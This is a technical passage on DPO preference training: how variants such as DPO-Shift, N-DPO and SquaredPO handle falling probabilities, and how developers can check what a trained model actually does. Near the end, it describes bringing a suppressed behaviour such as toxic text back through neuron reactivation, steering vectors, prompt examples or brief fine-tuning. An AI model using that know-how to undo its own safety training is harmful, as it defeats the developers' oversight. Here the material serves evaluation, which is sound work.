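The upward push is unchanged and the downward push shrinks by the factor f. Compared with a DPO step from the same starting point, the preferred response's log probability is higher by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × g_w·g_l. The gap between the two responses' log probabilities differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²), which is usually negative. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found a positive overlap in 71.4% of test pairs and a smaller gap in 81.7%. They describe a fundamental trade-off between the preferred response's probability and the margin.

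The theorem guarantees an improvement over DPO on average, but it does not guarantee that the preferred response will gain probability. That probability rises only if f is below |g_w|² / (g_w·g_l), and driving the probability of y_l to zero still minimises the loss, regardless of the probability of y_w.

A small change in f can have a large effect during training. With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the losses differ by 1.4 nats per token, or nearly 290 nats over 200 tokens. The effect on quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI judge scores out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B, while DPO-Shift scored 6.12 with f = 0.5, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. With f = 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, the model soon produced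 unreadable text.

*ACPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, reports that DPO-Shift only partly stopped the decline. Under DPO-Shift, the preferred response's reward levelled off after rising about half as much as it did under ACPO's own method.

### N-DPO and the outlier tokens

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise changes in the pair's total probability. Their first version adds this term to the loss:

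λ (log[(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))])²

Their illustration uses the same reference probabilities as the example above. The policy that keeps the pair's total probability has no penalty and the displaced policy has a penalty of 2λ, so their losses now differ, whereas under DPO they are equal.

For long responses, the total would be very sensitive to length and to small changes in each token. The method actually used, N-DPO, therefore replaces each probability with its geometric mean per token, in both the penalty and the DPO loss. This no longer conserves the real total. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and a mean token probability of 0.37. If the preferred response's mean rises to 0.47 and the dispreferred one's falls to 0.27, the penalty is zero, but the preferred response has gained 48 nats of log-probability and the dispreferred one has lost 63. The two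 responses together also account for a negligible share of what the model could write. The formula therefore cannot guarantee any protection against third responses, which has to come from the way training generalises.

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, but a language model's probabilities already add up to one. The penalty discourages changes to the rest of the distribution rather than supplying missing normalisation.

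Their more surprising finding is how unevenly displacement is spread over the tokens. They measured the change in log probability of every token in a set of responses and counted as outliers those that had lost more than 2 nats under DPO:

| | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that were outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change, all tokens | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Average change, outliers | −4.1 | −5.9 |
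| Largest fall in one token | −22.6 | −57.4 |
| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |

The last row follows from the others. The tokens with the largest falls were bound to account for a high share of the net fall, but two-thirds is still remarkable for 2% of the tokens. Many of these outliers were word fragments, punctuation marks or line breaks. If a model stops putting a line break in one place, the log-probability of the whole response can fall by 20 nats while the rest of the text remains just as likely. This helps to explain how answers can improve while the preferred responses become less probable. Some outliers could still be harmful, since losing a token such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

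With Llama 3.1 8B, N-DPO kept the probability of the preferred responses nearly level. But the average token lost 0.48 nats with Mistral and 0.38 with OLMo, more than under DPO. The N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs, so the larger losses may not be due to the penalty, but the penalty was not enough to prevent displacement.

### Replacing the KL penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the measure of distance from the reference model. Its method, SquaredPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log ρ, with β × (log ρ)/ρ, where ρ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. So the formulas that convert a DPO margin into a probability don't apply to SquaredPO.

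They prove that the new distance satisfies a condition necessary for resisting displacement, but acknowledge that the condition may not be sufficient. The example supports their caution, because under SquaredPO the displaced policy has a margin of about 58β and the policy that keeps the pair's total has a margin of 8β, so the loss favours displacement.

In practice the preferred responses still lost probability, but much less than under DPO. One likely reason is that pairs stop contributing to the gradient early. At the β of 0.01 used in the experiments, a dispreferred response that has lost 7 nats adds 77 to the margin, and if the preferred response's probability has not changed, the gradient on that pair is then practically zero. This would also fit SquaredPO's main advantage, its tolerance of long training. After four passes through a summarisation dataset, the SquaredPO model beat its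 starting point in 51.0% of comparisons, against 34.7% for DPO. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead, at 51.8% to 50.8%.

### The same pair under each loss

One of the gradient examples from the analysis of displacement had |g_w|² = 1, |g_l|² = 4 and an overlap of 1.5, and a DPO step lowered both responses. The table applies the other losses to it. It sets the downward strength b to 1 throughout, so that the rows differ only in the relative strength of the upward push:

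| Loss | a, with b = 1 | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term, 200 tokens, at the start | 1.1 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5, average over many steps | 1.5 | 0 | −1.8 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5, or Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5, at the start | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| BPO, α = 1, average over many steps | 2.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |

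Every gain for the preferred response comes with a smaller fall for the dispreferred one. If a exceeds 2.67, the dispreferred response rises as well. Bounded-DPO would reach that point once y_l had fallen to 60% of its reference probability, because its downward push on y_l weakens. Real gradients change during training, and *Rethinking DPO* reported that the probability of dispreferred responses fell, so this is a possible risk for closely related pairs, not a forecast.

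### Changing the pairs instead

The trade-off is steep only where the overlap is large, so another option is to keep DPO but use pairs with less overlap. Razin and colleagues' filter reversed the fall in refusals this way, but only by discarding at least 85% of the pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead treats pairs with a small margin separately.

Training again on new pairs of solutions sampled from the latest model can also help. When Pang and colleagues repeated their procedure this way, accuracy rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0% after the second and 81.6% after the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, so most of the improvement came from updating the model between rounds.

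The source of the dispreferred responses also matters. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write product reviews in a particular user's style. DPO's word-overlap score was 0.360 when the dispreferred responses were other users' real reviews and 0.332 when a language model had written them. The same paper tried four alternative losses, found no consistent gain over DPO and kept the original loss.

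A larger comparison supports that choice. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original after correcting for the 20 comparisons. The best variant averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for the original. Five runs per variant are too few to rule out modest gains, but the results make it hard to trust an advantage of one or two points from a single run.

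### Choosing by the outcome to avoid

If the main goal is to suppress a known bad response, most of these losses are a poor choice. They weaken or offset the push against y_l, and they need a wider margin to make it equally unlikely. Plain DPO on well-chosen pairs may work better, provided that someone checks what replaces the bad response. BPO is a partial exception because it acts on y_l whenever y_l is lagging behind.

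The case for holding the pair in place is stronger if the concern is that probability will move to an unknown third response. It is strongest for short answers, such as yes or no, where the pair accounts for much of the total probability. For long answers, none of these losses usefully limits the probability of a third response, and the only way to find out where the lost probability has gone is to sample from the trained model.

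For loss of general ability, Im and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained three models with each loss and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Loss | Mistral 7B: chat, general | Llama 3.1 8B: chat, general | OLMo 7B: chat, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2, – | 18.8, – | 4.5, – |
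| DPO | 23.7, −2.8 | 21.7, −3.3 | 9.0, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5, −1.0 | 25.0, +3.0 | 9.9, +0.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1, +3.9 | 4.1, +0.5 | 2.7, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2, +0.8 | 15.9, +1.4 | 4.4, +1.3 |

DPO-Positive preserved general ability on all three models but did not improve chat performance. N-DPO had the best chat scores, though Llama's score rose by 15%, not the 20% or more stated in the abstract. Part of the gain may come from length normalisation. In a separate test, Llama's chat score was 28.5 without the penalty and 29.4 with it, but these figures do not match the main results.

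Im and colleagues attribute the weak chat scores of the other two methods to both raising the probability of the preferred response unconditionally. The likelihood term does this, but DPO-Positive's penalty falls to zero once the preferred response is back at its reference probability. The likelihood term's collapse on Llama contrasts with the large gains that Pang and colleagues found in mathematics, using pairs that came from the model itself and had checkable answers. UltraFeedback instead contains other models' responses to open-ended requests, where imitating one particular text is less useful.

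A large gain in general ability can also mean that the DPO baseline had failed. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that adding a component to DPO raised Mistral 7B's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Without the component, the DPO model scored 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25. The same component left the average for another method, SimPO, at 36.4.

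A fall in the preferred response's probability may not need a remedy. *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant of DPO whose results improved while the log probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell. The paper still adds a likelihood term as a precaution against unstable training.

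## Checking what a trained model now does

Whichever loss a developer chooses, the training log records measurements on labelled texts, but the colleague who must approve the model wants to know how it answers. Finding out takes several checks, starting with the log and ending with deliberate attempts to bring the unwanted behaviour back.

Suppose the model answers questions from documents that a search tool supplies. It sometimes invents a source, so its developers ran DPO with β = 0.1 on pairs in which y_w cites only the supplied documents and y_l cites something that does not exist. At the end of training, their software scored a fixed sample of 1,000 training pairs and logged these averages:

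| Logged quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.33 |
| Reward of preferred responses | −2.0 |
| Reward of dispreferred responses | −7.0 |
| Margin | 5.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 |
| Log probability of preferred responses | −290 |
| Log probability of dispreferred responses | −285 |

### From logged rewards to nats

The developers can learn little from these rewards without knowing whether the values include β. The surest test is to score the same pairs before the first update, when the policy still equals the reference model. If the log probabilities were −270 for the preferred responses and −215 for the dispreferred ones, they have since fallen by 20 and 70 nats respectively. The logged rewards are a tenth of these changes, so they include β, and the log-ratio gap is 50 nats.

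When there is no starting score, the loss can sometimes show whether the logged margin includes β. If the logged margin of 5.0 left out β, which is 0.1 here, the margin inside the loss would average 0.5. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss would then be at least log(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.47. The actual loss is 0.33, so the logged margin must already include β. A loss above 0.47 would have been consistent with either reading.

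The sample needs to be fixed for the figures to be comparable. Figures logged during training come from whichever batches the trainer is processing, so they differ from one line to the next partly because the pairs differ. Many trainers also cut off responses above a maximum length, so the log probabilities of those responses cover only the part that was kept.

The logged accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, not the share of correct answers. In the other 12% of pairs, the probability of y_l relative to the reference model is at least as high as that of y_w, even though the average margin is 5. It is worth saving the four log probabilities for every pair so that someone can examine those cases.

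### Whether y_l fell, and whether y_w overtook it

The average log probability of y_l has fallen from −215 to −285. Suppose that 97% of the dispreferred responses have also lost probability. The usual argument from margins then reaches the right conclusion for these texts. But the average log probability of y_w is still 5 nats below that of y_l, because the margin of 5.0 is less than the 5.5 needed to reverse the reference model's 55-nat lead for y_l. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which y_w is the more probable response, has risen from 30% to 48%.

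Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for cases where y_w has become more probable relative to y_l than it was under the reference model, but is still less probable than y_l. How undesirable this is depends partly on response length. If the preferred responses average 260 tokens and the dispreferred ones 200, the preferred text is more probable per token, with a log-probability of about −1.1 nats per token against −1.4.

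In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* showed that ranking accuracy can be far below the accuracy in a training log. In four chat models trained with DPO or RLHF, y_w was the more probable response in only 40% to 42% of pairs on one validation set. By the paper's calculation, perfect training would have reached at least 90% for three of the four models at every β it considered. Scoring per token raised the results to 53% or 54%, so response length explains why they were below half but not why they were so far below the ideal.

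The same paper reports training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with DPO on HH-RLHF. At the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. If the reference model puts y_l ahead by c nats, the ranking reverses only when the loss on that pair drops below log(1 + e^−βc). For a lead of 55 nats at β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.004, about an eightieth of the average loss in the example.

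Ranking accuracy can be much higher with other settings and data, as in Liu, Liu and Cohan's runs with a very small β. Another example is *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), in which Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B to prefer answers supported by the supplied documents, and to prefer a refusal when the documents are insufficient. They call the result a reward model, but their accuracy on general-domain pairs is ranking accuracy, because they score each response by the model's own log probability, with no reference model.

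On 373 general-domain test pairs, ranking accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.9% to 76.9%. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone reached 60.3%. When the documents could not answer the question, the model ranked the refusal first in 78% of pairs, up from 30%, but when one answer was more complete than the other, it ranked the more complete answer first in only 50%.

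Franzone and colleagues report a larger rise on 156 legal pairs, from 56.4% to 91.7%, using log probability per token. In the original legal data, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so a summed log probability would largely have measured length. They also rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar. Because both the training and test data contain rewritten responses, some of the 91.7% may come from the model recognising the templates used in the rewriting. They did not test whether the trained models write better answers.

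### Scoring pairs that training did not use

A model can learn the particular texts in its training pairs, so the developers repeat the comparison on 500 pairs with new prompts. They also ask another model to reword each of the 500 dispreferred responses while keeping the invented source:

| Average | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Held-out pairs, y_l reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of y_w, nats | −20 | −28 | −28 |
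| Log-ratio of y_l, nats | −70 | −48 | −30 |
| Margin | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Pairs with a positive margin | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| Pairs in which y_w is more probable | 48% | 39% | 33% |

The margin is much smaller on new prompts and almost disappears when the wording of y_l changes. The reworded responses lost 30 nats, only slightly more than the 28 lost by the good answers. Training seems to have lowered the probability of a certain writing style more than the probability of inventing sources.

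When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, it was unclear how well the implicit reward judges unfamiliar responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with separate reward models they trained from the same language models on the same preference data. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

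The difference between the two rewards also appeared in further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, labelling new responses with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

An explanation came from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of a response, which tends to reflect the meaning. The implicit reward adds up log probabilities of particular tokens. To see what follows from this, they hold the hidden states fixed and let training change only the token vectors. Raising the log probability of a token v in one context then changes that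 of a token u in another context in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden states, multiplied by

(1 if u = v, otherwise 0) − P(u in v's context) − P(v in u's context) + Σ_t P(t in u's context) × P(t in v's context)

where t runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "great" a probability of 0.45, "excellent" 0.45 and a third word 0.10. When training raises "great", the multiplier is 0.515 for "great" and −0.485 for "excellent". The synonym loses almost as much as the rewarded word gains. The signs reverse for a dispreferred response, so pushing down one wording of a bad answer can raise another.

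Training a real network also changes its hidden states, which can have the opposite effect, as they probably did for the paraphrase in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the token-level effect was clearly stronger in a small controlled test by Razin and colleagues. They trained models on prompts containing a statement, with four agreeing responses as preferred and four disagreeing ones as dispreferred. The implicit reward always ranked these wordings correctly, but it ranked only about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the order of the paraphrases. The separate reward model ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly.

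Eight fixed responses make an extreme dataset. The results were less one-sided when they trained six language models on larger collections:

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
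| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset and close to chance on other mathematics problems. A random split of the training data would not have revealed this weakness. After training on chat, though, it was more accurate than the separate model on mathematics and code, which the token-level explanation does not account for. The ten-point gap on UltraFeedback's own test pairs also conflicts with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data, though the two experiments used different models and settings.

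The implicit reward has done better at judging the model's own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sampled 500 pairs of responses from zephyr-7b-beta and compared several rewards with GPT-4o's judgements. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. With 500 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about four points, so the implicit reward's lead over the second reward model may be due to chance.

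Chen and colleagues then used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 new responses to each prompt and ran DPO on these pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.7% to 20.7% for zephyr-7b-beta and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. They had to correct for length, because the best responses by unadjusted reward averaged 1,031 characters more than the worst. They also mixed in original preference data to limit forgetting, and they saw no further improvement beyond three rounds. For the developers in the example, this supports using the implicit reward to sort the model's own samples for review, but not relying on it alone to evaluate them.

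### Sampling answers and counting

A model can rank responses almost perfectly and still be unable to generate the good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on a graph puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point once and returning to the start. On new graphs, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, but the model did not generate a single correct route. They also prove that the implicit reward of every correct answer can exceed that of every incorrect one by δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For a margin of 1 at β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so if correct answers started with a total probability of one in a trillion, it would still be below one in 45 million.

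Ranking accuracy can improve while the model's answers get worse. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that in the Pythia 2.8B runs, ranking accuracy and the win rate of generated answers rose together early in training. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling.

The developers therefore have to sample. They collect 3,000 prompts like those that users will send and generate one answer to each, with the settings they will use in deployment. They do this for the reference model as well, and classify every answer, whether or not it resembles anything in the training pairs:

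| Kind of answer | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a source | 240 (8.0%) | 90 (3.0%) |
| Names no source, although the documents contain one | 30 (1.0%) | 210 (7.0%) |
| Reveals private data from a document | 0 | 0 |
| None of these faults | 2,730 (91.0%) | 2,700 (90.0%) |

Invented sources have become less common, and the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of a percentage's uncertainty, was 7.1% to 9.0% before training and is 2.4% to 3.7% now. But the model now often avoids naming any source. No training pair contained such an answer, so the logged margins did not measure this behaviour. The overall share of faulty answers was 9% before training and is 10% now. In the refusal experiments, DPO made refusals rarer, and that harm also showed up only in sampled answers.

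Private data never appeared, but this does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in 3,000 independent answers is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers would reveal private data a thousand times. When n samples contain zero cases, the upper limit is about 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 clean samples to rule out a rate of 0.01% and about 3 million to rule out one in a million. The reference model had no cases either, so the test provides no evidence that training reduced the risk.

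The limit depends on how the developers chose the prompts. Sampling 100 answers to each of 30 prompts also gives 3,000 answers, but if some prompts always trigger the behaviour and others never do, there are effectively only 30 observations. The upper limit on the share of prompts that trigger it is then 9.5%. A sample of ordinary prompts, however large, puts no limit on how often the behaviour occurs when someone is trying to extract private data.

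Classifier errors also affect the measured rate. If the classifier catches only half of the real cases, zero detections in 3,000 answers are compatible with a rate of 0.2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about 30 for a model that has no real cases. Someone should read a random sample of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged.

Sampling directly estimates the total probability of a kind of answer, whereas the set bound requires the smallest margin between good and bad responses. If a behaviour is too rare to turn up in a sample, it helps to sample from the prompts most likely to cause it, though the result is then a rate for those prompts rather than for ordinary use.

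### Whether the ability is still there

A model that rarely does something may still be able to do it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined this in GPT2-medium, a small, older language model. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts known to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

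Before training the model with DPO, Lee and colleagues found neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small changes spread across the network shifted the hidden states so that the neurons became less active. The researchers concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they brought the toxic behaviour back by reactivating the vectors.

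Their account of the mechanism was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several pre-DPO models and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from elsewhere in the network, but this is not evidence that the models have lost the ability to produce toxic text.

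Newer work also suggests suppression. DPO can separate two tokens just by shifting the hidden state, as in the experiments with one-word answers. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the whole effect of DPO as a shift in one fixed direction. This approximation is local, and the reasoning behind it applies only while both responses share the same preceding text. To the extent that it holds, shifting the hidden state in the opposite direction would undo the training.

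*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a model that had not yet gone through DPO to compute a steering vector for refusals, a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to make refusals more or less likely. The vector still changed how often models refused after preference training, though it had less effect on models that had been trained with the vector added. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) likewise attributes improvements in using supplied documents after DPO and two other kinds of training to mechanisms that the model already had.

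Training may also change something other than what the labels were about. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter on preference data. The adapter could act only by strengthening or weakening interpretable features of a model, and it relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting compared with those for concepts such as honesty. Because the adapter is a stand-in for ordinary preference training, the result is a reason to test for the same pattern in a DPO model but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

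The developers can start with log probabilities they already have. The log probability of the held-out dispreferred responses fell by 48 nats on average. Suppose 36 of those nats came from the first ten tokens. The remaining 190 or so tokens then lost only 12 nats in total, about 0.06 each, so the model would continue almost as before once given the opening. To check this, the developers can give both the trained model and the reference model the opening words of an answer with an invented source and let them finish it. If the trained model invents a source 71% of the time and the reference model 78%, training has mainly taught the model not to begin such answers.

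Other attempts to elicit the unwanted behaviour might put examples of it in the prompt, steer the hidden states, or fine-tune the model briefly on a few bad answers. Because fine-tuning can also teach a new ability, the model should be compared with a similar one that never had the behaviour. If it relearns the behaviour much faster than the other model learns it, it has probably kept most of what it needs to produce it.

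### What each check can establish

| Check | Result in the example | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | Log-ratio gap of 50 nats | How far y_l has fallen relative to y_w, on average over labelled pairs | How often the model gives any kind of answer |
| Absolute log probabilities | y_l down 70 nats; y_w more probable in 48% of pairs | Whether a particular text has become less probable, and whether y_w has overtaken it | Which responses gained the lost probability |
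| Held-out and reworded pairs | Margins of 2.0 and 0.2 | Whether the margin extends to similar new prompts and wordings | Whether the model can write the responses it ranks first |
| Samples | Invented sources in 3.0% of answers; private data in at most about 0.1% | The rate of a behaviour on prompts like those sampled, including third responses | Rates too low for the sample size, or rates on hostile prompts |
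| Attempts to bring the behaviour back | 71% after a supplied opening | That the ability remains, if an attempt succeeds | That the ability has gone, if every attempt fails |
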